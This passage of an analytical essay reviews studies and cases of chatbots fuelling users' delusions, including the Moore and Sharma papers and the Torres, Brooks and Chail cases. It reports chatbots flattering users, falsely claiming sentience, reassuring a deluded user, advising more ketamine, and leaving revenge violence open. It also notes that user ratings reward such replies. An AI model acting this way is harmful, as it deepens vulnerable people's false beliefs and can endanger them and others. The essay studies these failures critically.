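*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the content of conversations that appear to come from the same 19 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It sorts messages by 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, which happened in 21.2% of chatbot messages.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, but that figure includes messages that summarised what the user had said, which a good listener might also do. A narrower measure is probably more informative: 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea they had just expressed was the kind that becomes worth billions.

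Moore and colleagues noticed that in such replies, chatbots commonly rephrased the user's idea, extended it and then declared it important. This looks like amplifying rather than mirroring. But the researchers did not score how strong the user's statements and the chatbot's replies were on a common scale, so the gain cannot be calculated from the logs.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These messages may keep people talking, as Dohnány and colleagues would predict, but people already attached to a chatbot are also more likely to express affection and to write for hours.

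The study has no comparison group. The researchers excluded logs that did not appear to show delusions, and they did not examine conversations of similar length in which the user remained well. Chatbots might flatter users who remain well just as often, so we cannot infer from a high rate of sycophancy in 19 harmful cases how much sycophancy raises the risk of harm.

### How often conversations distort beliefs

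To estimate how common such conversations are, researchers need to sample users in general, not only those who report harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for replies that could distort a user's view of reality and for signs that this had happened.

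| | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |

A conversation had severe potential if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information. Signs that a user had adopted a belief included statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions based on the belief, such as ending a relationship. Conversations that the researchers rated as having only moderate potential could also contain these signs, so the second row is not a subset of the first.

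The true share of users who adopted distorted beliefs could be higher, since many would not tell Claude about it. But the categories also cover more than delusion. The distortions were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. A user who accepts Claude's claim that an ex-partner is a narcissist may well be mistaken without being deluded.

The automated ratings were within one level of a human's rating in over 95% of test cases, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Because severe conversations are rare, rating even a small share of the moderate ones as severe could change the figure of 0.076% considerably.

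The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If someone had 100 conversations a year and each carried an independent 0.048% risk, the chance of at least one distorted belief would be about 4.7%. But the risk is probably concentrated in a much smaller group who have many such conversations. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. Conversations with more vulnerable users were also more likely to distort beliefs.

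Some of their findings resemble the proposed loop. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically sought this validation and built on it, sometimes turning a suspicion into an elaborate story of surveillance by relatives, colleagues or government agencies. In most of the groups the researchers sorted these conversations into, the potential for distortion increased as the conversation went on.

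Selection could produce part of that increase, because the researchers were describing conversations that had reached at least a moderate level, and many of them would have started lower. But selection alone does not explain why conversations in which Claude made moral judgements for users mostly stayed stable, since the researchers chose those conversations in the same way. Escalation seems more typical of beliefs about what is happening than of judgements about who is right.

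Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on such ratings without other safeguards could make the problem worse. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower them seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, because the mix of people who submit ratings may also have changed.

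### Torres, Brooks and Chail

Individual cases can show how a delusion develops over weeks, unlike a sample of separate conversations. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

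Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, spent about three weeks in 2025 developing what he believed was a revolutionary mathematical theory with ChatGPT. According to the New York Times, he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He began to lose faith in the theory after describing it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true. Unlike ChatGPT, Gemini had not produced weeks of encouragement that could influence its reply. One case proves little, but this is what one would expect if a chatbot's earlier replies help to sustain a delusion by influencing its later ones.

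In both cases, the user seems to have grown more certain of a belief that also became more elaborate. Brooks also asked the chatbot to assess its own reliability and then treated the answer as independent evidence, which a simulated Bayesian user has no need to do.

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot, which responded admiringly when he said he was an assassin. He described the attack as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians.

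A court sentenced Chail to nine years in 2023. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic, but found that his homicidal thoughts had come first. His plans also appear to have begun before he created the chatbot in December 2021. Dohnány and colleagues cite a report of the case as an example of chatbot use that appears to have driven harmful patterns of thought. The court's findings fit a more limited role for the chatbot, encouraging an existing plan.

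The chat logs also contain encouragement of this kind. Moore and colleagues verified 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases. They encouraged or facilitated it in either 17% or 33% of cases; the paper gives both figures. One user believed that an AI company had killed his chatbot girlfriend and threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and left open the possibility of revenge afterwards.

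### Who ends up in the record

The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by early 2026, when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. This shows that such cases extend beyond a few famous ones. It does not give a rate, because nobody knows how many other cases the organisation never heard about, or how many of the 300 would have occurred without a chatbot.

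These kinds of evidence also overlap. The Human Line Project supplied many of the chat logs, and some of the participants had already appeared in news stories. Brooks helped put Moore and colleagues in touch with participants. The same case can therefore appear as a news report, in the organisation's count and as one of the 19 logs.

People who share their chat logs with researchers have usually concluded that the chatbot harmed them. Those who still believe their delusion have no reason to share theirs, and neither do those who briefly entertained a strange idea and dropped it. The logs may therefore leave out both the most persistent cases and the mildest.

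Some users would have developed delusions without a chatbot. ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users by the time Sharma and colleagues wrote. If one in 10,000 of them developed a delusion in a given year for unrelated reasons, that would be 80,000 people, many of whom would presumably talk to ChatGPT about their beliefs. Their chat logs could look much like those of people whose delusions the chatbot had caused.

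New technologies have long supplied the content of delusions. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 description of patients who believed a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed. Later delusions involved radio and television. Unlike those devices, a chatbot replies, and one that validates a belief could affect how the delusion develops even if it did not start it.

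Prior vulnerability therefore does not rule out a feedback loop. In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, a user who already leans toward a false belief becomes surer of it even at a low loop gain. A person with a tendency to psychosis might drop a suspicion if friends questioned it, but develop a lasting delusion if a chatbot confirmed it every night. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to follow similar people who use different chatbots, or compare people who became deluded with equally vulnerable users who did not.

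Researchers could not ethically try to induce delusions, but they could test ways to prevent them. They could randomly give some consenting users a chatbot that challenges implausible claims or periodically starts afresh, and see whether fewer of them develop fixed false beliefs. Severe cases are rare, so a trial would need either very many participants or a milder outcome that is easier to observe.

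### From delusion to political extremity

Even a proven feedback loop of delusion would not show that chatbots radicalise people politically. In the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the most common themes were pseudoscientific theories and AI sentience, each appearing in nine. They also list themes such as supernatural powers and a feeling of being watched, but not political ideology.

The social setting also differs. Few people would agree with a user who claims to have discovered faster-than-light travel, so a chatbot may be that user's only source of support. Someone with extreme political views can already find supporters and arguments online, so a chatbot would add less agreement, although its agreement might be more convenient or better suited to their views.

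A delusion can also keep growing as the user adds new beliefs, which has no equivalent on a political scale. A user who believes a chatbot is conscious may next decide that its developers are imprisoning it, and then that they are spying on the user. These steps don't move the user further along a fixed line from opposition to support, which is what the opinion models describe. The chat-log model instead measures how often people endorse delusions of any kind.

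Conspiracy theories may combine false claims with hostility toward a political group. Chail's plan combined a historical grievance with psychosis. To learn whether a chatbot makes views like these more extreme, researchers would have to track users' factual beliefs separately from their views on what should be done. The logs would need labels for both, and for how strongly each message expresses them.
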